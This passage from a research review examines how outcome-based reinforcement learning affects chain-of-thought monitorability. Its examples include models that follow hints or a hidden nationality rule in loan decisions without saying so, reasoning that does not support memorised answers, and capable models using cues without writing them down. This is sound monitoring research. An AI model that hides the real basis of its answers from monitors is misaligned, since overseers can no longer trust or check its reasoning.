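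The loss can be larger when a model keeps seeing the same problems. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 problems, the share of unanimous groups rose towards 100% as the simulated model mastered them. However, a result from Xiong and colleagues' experiment on difficulty fits this explanation poorly. Easy mathematics problems left the smaller model more monitorable than hard ones did, although easy problems should run out of mixed groups sooner. The result would fit if the hard set contained many problems that the model never solved.

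Two techniques help maintain the signal. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and draws new ones until it has enough mixed groups. It was the fastest of the three methods compared in Bay and Yearick's simulation, though it needed 3.5 times as much sampling. The other technique is the usual division by the standard deviation. With large groups, it makes the pull on a problem proportional to √(p(1 − p)) instead of p(1 − p), so raising accuracy from 0.5 to 0.95 reduces the pull by 56% instead of 81%. In the toy case, however, both techniques would only bring the trait to its ceiling of 0.30 sooner. If a plateau persisted in a run with plenty of mixed groups, a lack of signal could not be the whole cause.

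Many runs also include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting behaviour and remains when the reward signal vanishes. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined 190 problems on which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was right in all of 512 attempts or wrong in all of them. On these problems, the advantage vanished and the penalty dominated the updates. The penalty could also undo part of an early side benefit by pulling the model back towards its starting behaviour.

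Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, measured how such a penalty limits a trait. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters against a learned reward model, not on outcomes checked by a program. They raised the reward for headers, bold text and lists, and compared three penalty strengths. Formatting increased at about the same pace in all three cases at first. Under the weakest penalty, it levelled off at about 7.4 more formatting elements per response than in a control run. Under a penalty four times as strong, it levelled off at 3.9 more, in less than half the time. A trait can therefore stop rising while the reward still favours it. Where the penalty is the cause, weakening it should raise the plateau.

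### Rapid reward gains without sound reasoning

A model can also saturate its training reward by learning answers without learning to reason. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO, sometimes on only eight problems. They defined saturation as the first step where the average training reward reached 99% of its highest value.

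When trained on eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B saturated at step 302 and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct at step 55. Nearly all their improvement on MATH-500, a separate test set, came before saturation. Qwen gained 29.7 percentage points before it and at most another 1.5 afterwards, while Llama gained 10.8 points before it and none afterwards. We would expect this pattern if groups of answers that all receive the same reward provide no training signal.

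Rahman and colleagues then asked a judge model, OpenAI's o3, whether the reasoning in each response supported the final answer. They call this faithfulness, though such reasoning can still leave out a hint the model used. On the mathematics problems, the Llama model's reasoning supported its correct answers much less often than the Qwen models' reasoning did. The researchers concluded that the Llama model had memorised many of the answers. Separately, they replaced many of the reference answers with common wrong ones. The Llama model's training reward rose almost as fast as before, so it could evidently learn wrong answers nearly as easily as right ones.

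The Llama model's responses to the training problems were more varied than those of the Qwen models, so trying too few approaches does not explain its results. However, much of that variety was in reasoning that did not support the answer.

Memorisation removes the selection pressure on good reasoning. The argument by Wen, Liu and colleagues holds only while correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. Suppose a model must at first reason through a problem, and sound reasoning succeeds 90% of the time while unsound reasoning succeeds 30% of the time. Once the model has memorised the answer, both may succeed 99% of the time. Sound reasoning then no longer covaries with the reward, so training on that problem stops favouring it, and the reasoning can stay poor despite a nearly perfect reward.

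The researchers also tested whether the starting model could be the cause. They fine-tuned Llama3.2-3B-Base on about 43,500 mathematics problems, either with full reasoning or with only the final solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning. The models trained on full reasoning wrote reasoning that supported their answers more often. Their reward also took longer to saturate, and they improved more on new problems. Extra pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text strengthened the effect but could not replace the examples of reasoning.

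This is fairly good evidence that behaviour before reinforcement learning limits what the reward can bring out, because the researchers deliberately changed the starting model instead of comparing models that already differed. It also fits the earlier suspicion that monitorability rises mainly in models that already write long chains of thought. However, each measurement of the reasoning during training used only eight prompts, with 16 attempts at each. Examples of full reasoning also teach a model to write at greater length and check its work, so their soundness may not have made the difference.

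### Why real traits can pass the ceiling or fall

In the toy case, the ceiling holds because f1 stays fixed. An experiment on wrong hints by Soubki and colleagues shows how badly that assumption can fail. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic questions with four options, and each prompt suggested an answer. They varied how often the suggestion was right from 10% to 90% across runs. They then tested the models on questions where the suggestion was always wrong, and measured how far it drew each model towards that answer.

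On these test questions, every answer that follows the hint is wrong. The frequency of hint-following among correct answers, f1, is therefore zero, and the toy case predicts that hint-following will die out. But in five of the nine runs where at least half the training hints were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint. It had earned rewards for copying correct hints during training, and it kept copying hints on questions where they were wrong.

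The other four runs did not end this way, although they differed from their counterparts only in the random seed. This is probably because the value of copying depends on what else the model has learned. Copying a hint that is right 75% of the time greatly improves accuracy while a model is still guessing at the arithmetic, but lowers it once the model can do the arithmetic. The arithmetic was learnable, since models trained without hints reached 99% accuracy. Whether copying has a positive or negative covariance with the reward may therefore depend on whether the model first learns to copy or to do the arithmetic.

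The Price equation still matched the measured change to within 0.016 on average in every condition, because its inputs included the updated model's probabilities on the test questions. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe the equation as a way to account for changes rather than forecast them.

Tests that use hints to measure openness usually depend on the same kind of carry-over. Xiong and colleagues, for example, trained on problems without hints and added hints only for testing. No answer in such a training run earns a reward for admitting to a hint, so any improvement must come from habits the model learned on prompts without hints.

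*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) describes one way an unrewarded trait rises with a rewarded one. A language model represents the text so far as a vector, a list of numbers, and its final layer turns that vector into a score for every possible next token. When an update to that layer raises a token's score after one text, it also raises that token's score after other texts with similar vectors. Tomihari found that the vectors were quite similar on average, with a cosine similarity of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

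Tomihari also proves that if these similarities are never negative, one part of the update for a rewarded token raises that token more than any other in every context. A phrase such as "the question suggests" could then spread from correct answers on one problem to problems where it makes no difference, which would push openness above its ceiling in the toy model. Phrases that leave out such remarks could also spread and push openness down. The rest of the update depends on how training changes the vectors themselves and can differ between contexts, so the spread is not entirely independent of context.

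The growth rule in the toy case is an idealisation, even on a single prompt. If a model has a separate adjustable score for each answer, as in the simulation by Soubki and colleagues, an ordinary gradient update favours common correct answers over rare ones. Suppose a model gives an open correct answer 40% of the time and a correct answer that hides the hint 10% of the time. The open answer's probability grows by a larger factor, so the share of correct answers that are open rises from 80% towards 100%. If the two probabilities are swapped, that share falls from 20% towards zero. Falling entropy can therefore strengthen a trait or eliminate it, depending on which correct answer was more common at the start.

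Many runs use Adam, an optimiser that turns gradients into parameter changes using a running average of recent gradients, an effect called momentum. At the usual setting, a gradient still has about 35% of its original weight in that average ten updates later. The model's parameters can therefore keep changing for a while after the problems that caused the change have stopped providing any signal. Momentum alone would not change f1 in the toy case, since all correct answers there have the same history of rewards. In a real model, however, it can carry changes from one batch of problems into the next.

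Adam also rescales the step for each parameter, so answers with equal rewards may grow at different rates. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) examined Adam's effect in a toy model where training on one task affects others and the rewards come from the model's own outputs. Switching to Adam changed the rates in the theory, but the threshold for collapse still depended in the same way on how strongly the tasks were coupled. This gives some reason to think that the optimiser affects when a plateau occurs more than whether it occurs, though nobody has shown this for openness.

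For traits inside the model, transmission can outweigh selection. Soubki and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment while training all the layers. Over the first three updates of one run, selection raised the average activity of one feature by 0.097, because answers with more of it became more likely. Transmission, the change in the model's response to a given text, lowered the average by 0.143, so it fell by 0.046 overall. This can't explain a fall in how often a model admits to following hints, because that trait is a property of the text. But it does suggest that a fixed internal feature may be an unreliable way to track openness.

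Wang and colleagues provide the best test of how long a starting covariance remains useful. They altered a reward model in several ways to change the reward for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources. Before training, they predicted the effects using only samples from the current model and the scores from the old and new reward models. After 200 steps, these features had moved in the predicted direction in all 20 cases where the forecast was consistent across starting models. The forecasts also explained 82% of the variation in how much formatting and length changed. Response length moved largely as predicted too, although the researchers had not set out to alter the reward for length.

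Forecasts of quality did not stay accurate as long. In every run, the researchers measured how much the original reward model overrated the responses compared with two stronger judges. They had predicted which alterations would narrow or widen this gap. Over steps 20 to 30, the predicted and actual rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the correlation was −0.77, so the ranking had roughly reversed. For three ordinary upgrades to a better reward model, the predicted order still held at step 200.

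Wang and colleagues measured the covariance again after 400 steps of a related experiment and found that it had doubled in one setting and changed sign in another. They recommend recomputing it at a later checkpoint. The same precaution makes sense for side benefits, because a trait that correlates with correct answers at the start of training may not do so a few hundred steps later.

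## Concentration on answers the starting model already gave

One popular explanation for the plateau is that outcome-based training mainly sharpens a model, which means concentrating probability on a few answers the starting model could already produce. If those answers have a beneficial trait, such as open reasoning, the trait becomes more common early in training. The increase stops when little variety is left, because GRPO can't favour open reasoning once a model's attempts at a problem all look alike.

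A model might go through everything in the prompt on half of its attempts and do a quick calculation on the other half. If it mentions a hint in 60% of the thorough attempts and 10% of the quick ones, it mentions the hint in 35% of attempts overall. If the thorough attempts are right more often, training concentrates on them and the overall rate rises until it levels off at 60%, a limit set by the starting model, as in the toy case with a ceiling. If the quick attempts are right more often, the overall rate falls towards 10%.

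### The entropy law

The usual measure of variety is entropy. If a model gives the possible next tokens probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy at that point is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token, about 0.33 for a 90–10 split between two tokens, and 0.69 for an even split. Researchers usually average it over all the tokens in many responses.

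In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics or programming. Entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates, rising to 94% and 93% by update 800. By default, the runs had no KL penalty to pull the model back towards its starting point, so such a penalty can't explain why accuracy levelled off.

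The relation between the two curves fitted a simple formula:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

Here R is accuracy on validation problems, H is the average entropy per token on the training prompts, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. The term exp(H) is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy, so it is 2 for an even choice between two tokens and 1 when the next token is certain. The constant a is how much accuracy rises when exp(H) falls by 1. As H nears zero, R nears b − a, the highest accuracy possible under the law.

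With a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, for example, accuracy is about 30% at an entropy of 0.7 and 48% at an entropy of 0.1, and it can't pass 50%. The model has therefore made about 90% of the possible gain by the time entropy falls to 0.1. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm did not change the curve.

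Cui and colleagues also explained why entropy falls. For one idealised type of update with step size η,

change in H ≈ −η × Cov(ln π, A)

where π is the probability of an answer and A is its advantage. This is the selection term of the Price equation with an answer's improbability, −ln π, as the trait. Entropy falls when the likelier answers tend to be the better ones. If a model has only one right and one wrong answer to choose between, and the right one goes from 70% to 80%, entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.50. If the right answer goes from 30% to 40%, entropy rises from 0.61 to 0.67. Training should therefore remove variety fastest on problems the model usually gets right, and Cui and colleagues did find higher covariances on easier prompts.

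### How the law fared in later tests

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, recorded the covariance during several training runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that it generally correlated weakly with the actual change in entropy. They suspect the optimiser explains the weak correlation, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps and the runs used a version of Adam.

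A newer paper, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), supports the formula. It compared neighbouring checkpoints from 11 runs and found that the covariance predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases, with a rank correlation of 0.986. Changes between single steps are noisy, and longer intervals may average out the noise, which could explain part of the disagreement. The covariance is probably a decent guide to whether entropy will rise or fall over many steps.

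The link between entropy and accuracy looks weaker. Jin and colleagues also trained the same model with a bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. In two further variants, the model learned either only from tokens with advantages of zero or more, or only from those with advantages of zero or less. The accuracies below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Entropy of the trained model | Accuracy |
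|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.37 | 20.4% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.02 | 45.0% |
| GRPO with the entropy bonus | 0.31 | 45.4% |
| Advantages of zero or more only | 0.01 | 42.3% |
| Advantages of zero or less only | 0.88 | 42.7% |

Accuracy more than doubled in every run, whether entropy collapsed, stayed roughly steady or also more than doubled. These results don't contradict Cui and colleagues' fits, because they limited their law to training without entropy control and warned that it might not be universal. But a model evidently doesn't have to lose entropy to become more accurate, so the law is best read as a description of what happened in one common way of training.

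### Whether lower entropy makes models more monitorable

Xiong and colleagues measured entropy on prompts without hints and compared it with monitorability across checkpoints. On most tests, checkpoints with lower entropy were more monitorable. The correlation was about −0.82 for the smaller model on MedQA, a set of medical questions. They suggest the early gain may come partly from the model narrowing to reasoning patterns that are easier to monitor, without learning any new form of transparency.

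Entropy usually falls during training, so anything else that changes in one direction will correlate with it. For example, five checkpoints might have entropies of 0.60, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 and monitorability scores of 0.30, 0.50, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.50. The correlation is −0.94, but almost all of it comes from the first interval, because monitorability stays near 0.50 as entropy falls from 0.35 to 0.20. A third change could also drive both, such as increased attention to the prompt, which Xiong and colleagues also found to be associated with higher monitorability. To show that lower entropy causes higher monitorability, an experiment would have to change entropy while keeping the data and the reward fixed, as Jin and colleagues did when studying accuracy, and then run hint tests.

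Xiong and colleagues came closer to a direct test because they chose the difficulty of the problems themselves. Easy mathematics problems left the smaller model more monitorable than hard ones (0.39 against 0.21). They attribute this to the model rarely finding correct answers to hard problems, so that it gets too little reward to sharpen. This explanation fits the higher covariances that Cui and colleagues found on easier prompts, but it remains a hypothesis.

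Much of the gap comes from the mathematics tests, where the score was 0.45 after easy training and 0.06 after hard training. Without them, the averages are 0.37 and 0.25. It's also unclear how rare correct answers were. Xiong and colleagues sorted problems using success counts published with the dataset, and each hard problem had at least one success in 16 attempts. At a success rate of one in 16, about 64% of groups of 16 would contain at least one correct answer. Rewards may have been rarer than this suggests, because the training runs cut responses off at 4,096 tokens and hard problems tend to need long responses.

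Other evidence suggests that lower entropy doesn't always mean more monitorability. Jin and colleagues found that entropy generally fell further when the training data was less diverse. If concentration were all that mattered, narrow data should produce the most monitorable models. Xiong and colleagues found roughly the opposite. Late in training, monitorability rose most in the run on all four kinds of data and fell in the mathematics run. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different models and data, but it suggests that which patterns a model's outputs concentrate on matters more than the degree of concentration. Concentration can also do harm, since it tends to make models overconfident.

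### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Whether side benefits can go beyond what the starting model could do depends partly on whether outcome-based training adds abilities. Much of the debate about this concerns pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts. If training raises one success rate to 100% and drops the other to zero, average pass@1 rises from 5% to 50%, but average pass@100 falls from over 99% to 50%. The trained model is right far more often but can solve fewer problems. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that starting models overtook their trained versions on pass@k once k reached the hundreds.

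*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the reasoning models they started from. It splits each change in accuracy into three parts. Finishing is answering before the token limit. Reliability is being right more often among finished answers. Reach is the trained model's score on problems that the starting model finished eight times and always got wrong, minus the starting model's score on problems that the trained model finished eight times and always got wrong.

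At token limits of about 4,000 and 8,000, finishing made up 82% of the change. At the limits used in training, physics accuracy rose on average by 1.7 percentage points through finishing, 2.6 through reliability and 0.3 through reach. Reach added no more than 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, five still counted as new solutions after resampling or closer reading. Yang also used language models to look for the reasoning steps behind the gains in reliability. In each of 26 cases where a single step decided the outcome, the starting model had written that step in another of its attempts.

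The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can create new abilities comes from very long training. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews both sides of the debate. It describes ProRL, which combined prolonged training with a KL penalty and periodic resets. ProRL reported solutions that sampling from the starting model did not produce, with the largest gains where that model had struggled most. The review also describes work on theorem proving in which extra reward for unlikely correct answers widened the range of proofs a model could find.

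Yang's sample included ProRL's successor, ProRL v2, which trained for 3,000 steps. It accounted for two of the five genuine physics solutions, although its measured reach was small. Reach excludes problems on which the starting model ran out of tokens even once. If it included problems that the starting model never solved but sometimes failed to finish, ProRL v2's reach would be 6.7 points. Some of that would be due to the token limit, but even with 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of such problems that their trained versions got right. Across the 16 models with a stated number of training steps, the number of steps had almost no correlation (0.13) with a stricter version of reach, which counts only problems that one model always got wrong and the other solved at least half the time.

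This evidence suggests that outcome-based training mostly makes small open models more reliable and more likely to finish on time, though long training may also add some new abilities. None of the evidence comes from models as large as the ones leading companies train.

Learning to finish within the token limit also complicates the link between entropy and monitorability. Yang's study included both starting models that Xiong and colleagues used, and at the tighter limits the starting models often ran out of tokens before answering. An unfinished response earns no reward for correctness, so early training under a 4,096-token limit probably taught the models to finish. In a separate run by Yang, training halved the number of words such as "wait" and "actually" in each response. Learning to finish could therefore lower entropy and change what a monitor sees, even if lower entropy doesn't itself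 make the reasoning clearer.

### Training on random rewards

Some models improve even when their rewards are random. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this effect in *Probe with Participation Trophies* to study what a starting model can already almost do. They took checkpoints from different stages of OLMo-2's original training, before any reinforcement learning, and trained each one on synthetic arithmetic problems with either correct or random rewards.

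An early checkpoint barely improved with either correct or random rewards. A checkpoint from the end of the main pretraining stage gained an average of 79.5 percentage points with correct rewards and 4.3 with random ones. A slightly later checkpoint, trained on a small amount of more specialised text, gained an average of 26.8 points with random rewards. Four of the eight runs rose from 13.5% accuracy to between 59% and 77.5%.

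The effect varied widely across 12 checkpoints from this later stage. The average change under random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. But the effect did depend on the starting model. When Mao and colleagues gave two checkpoints the same responses and the same random rewards, the later checkpoint gained more (4.5 points versus 0.6 with one set of responses, and 13.7 versus 2.9 with the other). A checkpoint's current accuracy was a poor guide to how much it could improve. Two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

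Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the large gains must come from something the model already had. This supports part of the sharpening account, but the entropy law does not explain it. As *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out, random rewards are independent of how likely an answer is. The expected covariance is therefore zero, and the formula cannot predict whether entropy will rise or fall.

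Random rewards would also be a useful control for side benefits. If openness rose as much with random rewards as with rewards for correct answers, a link between openness and correctness could not be the cause. The two kinds of reward did have different effects on another trait in an earlier paper, *Mirage or Method?*, where rewarding correct answers changed how often Qwen2.5-7B wrote code and random rewards did not. A control for openness would need many seeds because the random-reward runs varied so much.

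### How good answers can become rare

Training can also concentrate probability on the wrong answers. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that the basic algorithm underlying GRPO can make the best answers extremely rare even as average reward rises. They call this coverage collapse, where coverage means how readily a model produces the best answers. In their constructed example, the best answer starts with a probability of at least one in six, then becomes so rare that training almost stalls and recovery takes an exponentially large number of steps.

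A case with three answers shows how this can start. The best answer earns a reward of 1 and has a probability of 17%, a slightly worse one earns 0.9 and has 75%, and a bad one earns 0 and has 8%. The average reward is 0.845, so both good answers have positive advantages. But each answer's gradient is also proportional to its probability, so the common answer gets the larger update. A small training step therefore makes the common answer more likely and both others less likely, including the best one, while still raising the average reward.

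The theorem does not carry over directly to right-or-wrong rewards. With a single prompt and only two possible rewards, the best answers are the correct ones, so they must become more common if average reward rises. A collapse would need graded rewards, or several prompts competing for the same parameters. For side benefits, the more relevant danger is the one already described, that common correct answers that hide their use of a hint displace rarer ones that disclose it.

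A KL penalty towards the original model does not prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to let the model improve is too weak to protect the best answers. Huang and colleagues show that repeatedly replacing the reference model with the latest version of the trained model helps, because the penalty can then be strong at each stage without keeping the model close to its starting point. ProRL used such resets, which may explain why its model kept improving, although other features of the project may have mattered more.

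### What each view implies for side benefits

If side benefits come only from sharpening, the starting model's most typical correct answers determine their final level, and training longer on the same data would add little. Preventing entropy from falling should then shrink the benefits, even where it does not reduce accuracy.

On this view, a plateau need not be permanent, because a model can run out of variety on one kind of prompt and still have plenty on another. Jin and colleagues found that entropy fell less on prompts from subjects outside the training data. Xiong and colleagues trained models for 600 steps on everything except instruction following, then for another 600 on instruction following alone. The first stage had not exhausted the possible gains, since the second raised the best average g-mean² from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the smaller model, compared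 with training without it.

If long training does add abilities, openness could rise above or fall below the starting model's level. A model that finds a new way to solve a problem may explain it fully or skip most of the steps, and the reward for the answer is the same either way. Late changes in openness should then appear mainly on problems the starting model could not solve. The published curves don't separate those problems from the rest, so we can't yet tell from them which view is right.

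## Whether the task needs the reasoning to be written down

Outcome-based training may make a model's reasoning more open only where writing something down helps the model reach the right answer. If the model can use a cue or shortcut without mentioning it, attempts that mention it and attempts that don't earn the same reward, so training favours neither. On this account, openness rises while the model learns to write out the steps it can't do silently. It stops rising once the model has learned to write out those steps, even if many other influences on its answers remain unstated.

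### A task that needs written steps

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues studied a task of this kind in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026). The prompt lists the links of two separate chains in any order, then gives a starting point, and the model must name the end of the chain that contains it. Suppose the links are 3→7, 7→1, 1→5, 2→8, 8→4 and 4→6, and the starting point is 3. The model can look up one link at a time and write 7, then 1, then 5, but the reward depends only on the final 5.

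A large model could probably follow a chain this short without writing down the steps. But the researchers prove that a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with a fixed number of layers can't reliably solve the task in one step once the chains are long enough. The proof assumes a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity. They also prove that rewarding only the final answer leads a simplified one-layer transformer to follow the chain link by link, if enough training problems start near the end of a chain. Without those easy problems, learning becomes infeasible as the chains get longer.

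The trained model's output shows how it found its answer, although the intermediate steps were not rewarded. They did not need to be this clear, since a model that wrote 7, 3, 7, 1, 7, 1, 5 would get the same reward. The paper also constructs a model that wanders along the right chain for arbitrarily long before reaching the end. In the paper's simplified setting, training still settled on the direct route.

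### A rule the model can follow silently

In the opposite kind of task, the model can use the deciding fact without writing it down. In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to assess loan applications. The reward was mostly for the correct recommendation, with smaller amounts for the format. The hidden rule was to approve every Canadian applicant and reject every American. The model learned the rule within about 150 steps and followed it in 99.5% of 2,000 new cases.

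The model's reasoning never gave nationality as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, barely more than the 42.8% before training, and usually just in a summary of the application. For one 65-year-old man whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090, the reasoning described the deficit as minor if he was Canadian and as a serious risk if he was American.

The model's recommendation still depended largely on its written reasoning, even though that reasoning left out the reason for the decision. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses that did not mention nationality, changed the nationality in the prompt and kept the original reasoning. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. A test of whether the reasoning affects the answer therefore can't by itself show that the reasoning includes the real reason for the answer.

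Training also had little to reinforce, because the model hardly ever cited nationality to begin with. With other rules, such as approving everyone with a positive net income, the starting model sometimes cited the deciding attribute. Training then tended to make such statements more common if they had initially accompanied correct answers and less common if they had accompanied wrong ones, as the Price equation predicts. However, the changes were modest, and the study used one chat model, whose earlier training may have discouraged it from citing nationality or gender.

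Hint tests resemble the loan task more than the chain task, because a model can copy a suggested answer without discussing it. If the necessity account is right, any habits that carry over to hint tests, such as restating everything relevant in the prompt, must come from problems where writing out the reasoning helped.

### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured whether models come to depend on their reasoning during training. Their first metric, causal importance, compares the model's probability of giving its final answer after each part of the reasoning with the probability after all of it. If the reasoning has T tokens, p_k is the probability after the first k of them and p_T the probability at the end, then

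causal importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

The sum runs over every k from 1 to T. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal.

Suppose the probability of the final answer is 25% until some point in the reasoning, then jumps to 95% and stays there. The divergence between 25% and 95% is about 0.29 with natural logarithms, so causal importance is close to 0.29 if the jump comes at the end. It is about 0.15 if the jump comes halfway through, and zero if the model is already at 95% before it writes anything. Text after the jump therefore lowers causal importance even when the earlier text was essential.

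The second metric, sufficiency, measures whether someone else could get the answer from the reasoning. The researchers delete the answer from the text and have another model, GPT-4o-mini, predict it with and without the original question. The score is 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 otherwise. Reasoning that reads "17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so I add them" would probably score 1, since a reader can get 408 without seeing the question. "I will multiply the two numbers carefully" would probably score 0. A high score is weak evidence because the text can omit important steps and still point to one answer, but a score near zero means the reasoning is too vague to check.

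Yu and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 3 billion. The main results come from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection that includes geometry, logic puzzles and matrix operations. Under plain outcome reward, accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so cutting the reasoning short made little difference to the answer on those tasks.

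The two scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller improvements. On geometry problems, the trained model tended to write out slopes, line equations and intersections. On matrix problems, its reasoning often shrank to a vague plan, though accuracy still improved.

The best test of the necessity account was to train the same model to answer immediately, without reasoning. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was on average about 5 percentage points less accurate than the one trained to answer directly. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. Reasoning that the answer depended on, or that a reader could check, therefore appeared mostly where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy.

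However, a task that gains nothing from writing out the reasoning in one run may gain a lot in another. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks with scores close to zero and trained the model on a few worked explanations by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, before applying the same outcome reward as before. With 64 explanations, causal importance rose to about 0.4 and sufficiency to about 0.65. Without any, both scores fell early in training and stayed low. Accuracy stalled at around 30% without explanations but reached roughly 50% to 63% in the runs with more of them. Written reasoning could evidently help on these tasks, but the original model didn't write it well enough for outcome-based training alone to produce this benefit.

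The necessity account therefore has to consider whether the starting model succeeds more often when it writes out its reasoning than when it doesn't. It may not, even on a task that would benefit from careful reasoning. Final scores also correlated with initial scores (0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency), much as the sharpening account would predict.

### Harder problems and larger models

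Other researchers have tested when a trained model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B-IT, introduced an error into one step, removed everything after it and made the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (school-level word problems), 22.3% on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

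The type of error does not explain the difference. When the researchers introduced numerical errors into multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, 64.5% led to wrong answers. The model seems to have relied more on its written reasoning on problems that were hard for it. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes a similar pattern. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, simple classifiers could detect the final answer in the models' internal activations long before a monitor could find it in the written reasoning. On harder questions, the answer became detectable in both at a more similar pace.

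Xiong and colleagues found that hint tests gave lower monitorability scores on harder problems. Scores fell as logic puzzles got larger, and they were lower on a difficult set of science questions than on an easier one. This is plausibly because a model needs written steps more as problems get harder, if it solves them honestly, but can copy a hint just as easily on any problem. Xiong and colleagues similarly suggest that models fall back on hints, without clearly saying so, when a problem exceeds their ability.

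If reasoning stays open only when the task requires it to be written down, more capable models should show less open reasoning, because they can do more without writing. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without letting them reason in writing. GPT-5.5, the most capable model they tested, was right half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes. This task length has doubled roughly every year since 2019, although the 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days. On the median trend, it would reach about 25 minutes by 2030. A person needs much less than three minutes to notice a hint or a leaked answer and decide to use it, so a model like GPT-5.5 could do this without writing it down.

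### What the answer attends to

If monitorability rose because models relied more on their reasoning, we might expect the tokens in their answers to attend more to the reasoning. In a transformer, attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. Xiong and colleagues divided each response into prompt, reasoning and answer, measured the average share of attention that tokens in one part gave to another, and compared these shares with monitorability across checkpoints.

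Monitorability was higher when the reasoning and the answer attended more to the prompt, and often lower when the answer attended more to the reasoning. This fits the idea that models learn to attend more to the prompt, including any hints in it, without depending more on the reasoning they write. It may also help explain why instruction-following data produced the largest early gain, since a model has to track each constraint in those prompts.

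The attention result is only suggestive. A token's attention to all earlier text adds up to 1, so a larger share for one part means a smaller share for the rest. The measure also sums attention over all the reasoning tokens, so shorter reasoning could receive less attention just because it has fewer tokens. And a model can attend to text without using it.

Xiong and colleagues worried that a high score could give a false sense of monitorability, because hint tests alter the prompt and so would favour a model that attends to it. They therefore also changed the conclusion of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed with it. The results correlated strongly with g-mean² on most tasks for Qwen3-4B, but the relationship varied a lot outside mathematics for the smaller model. This makes it less likely that the gains came only from attention to the prompt, at least for Qwen3-4B.

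*Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence that training can make reasoning more informative while making the answer less dependent on it. The paper studies models that describe an image's flaws and then rate its quality. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model's ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with people's ratings, which fell to 0.05 when the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with its reasoning about a different image. After training with a reward for ranking images correctly, the correlation was 0.93, and the same replacement lowered it only to 0.92.

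The trained model's reasoning had nevertheless become more useful. When the researchers gave it to the original model, that model's correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.86. The quality of the text would therefore have suggested an improvement, even though the link between the text and the rating had nearly disappeared. The link remained stronger in a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different reward, whose correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.39 when it received the wrong reasoning. Judging an image may depend much less on words than solving an equation does, so the result may not carry over to mathematics.

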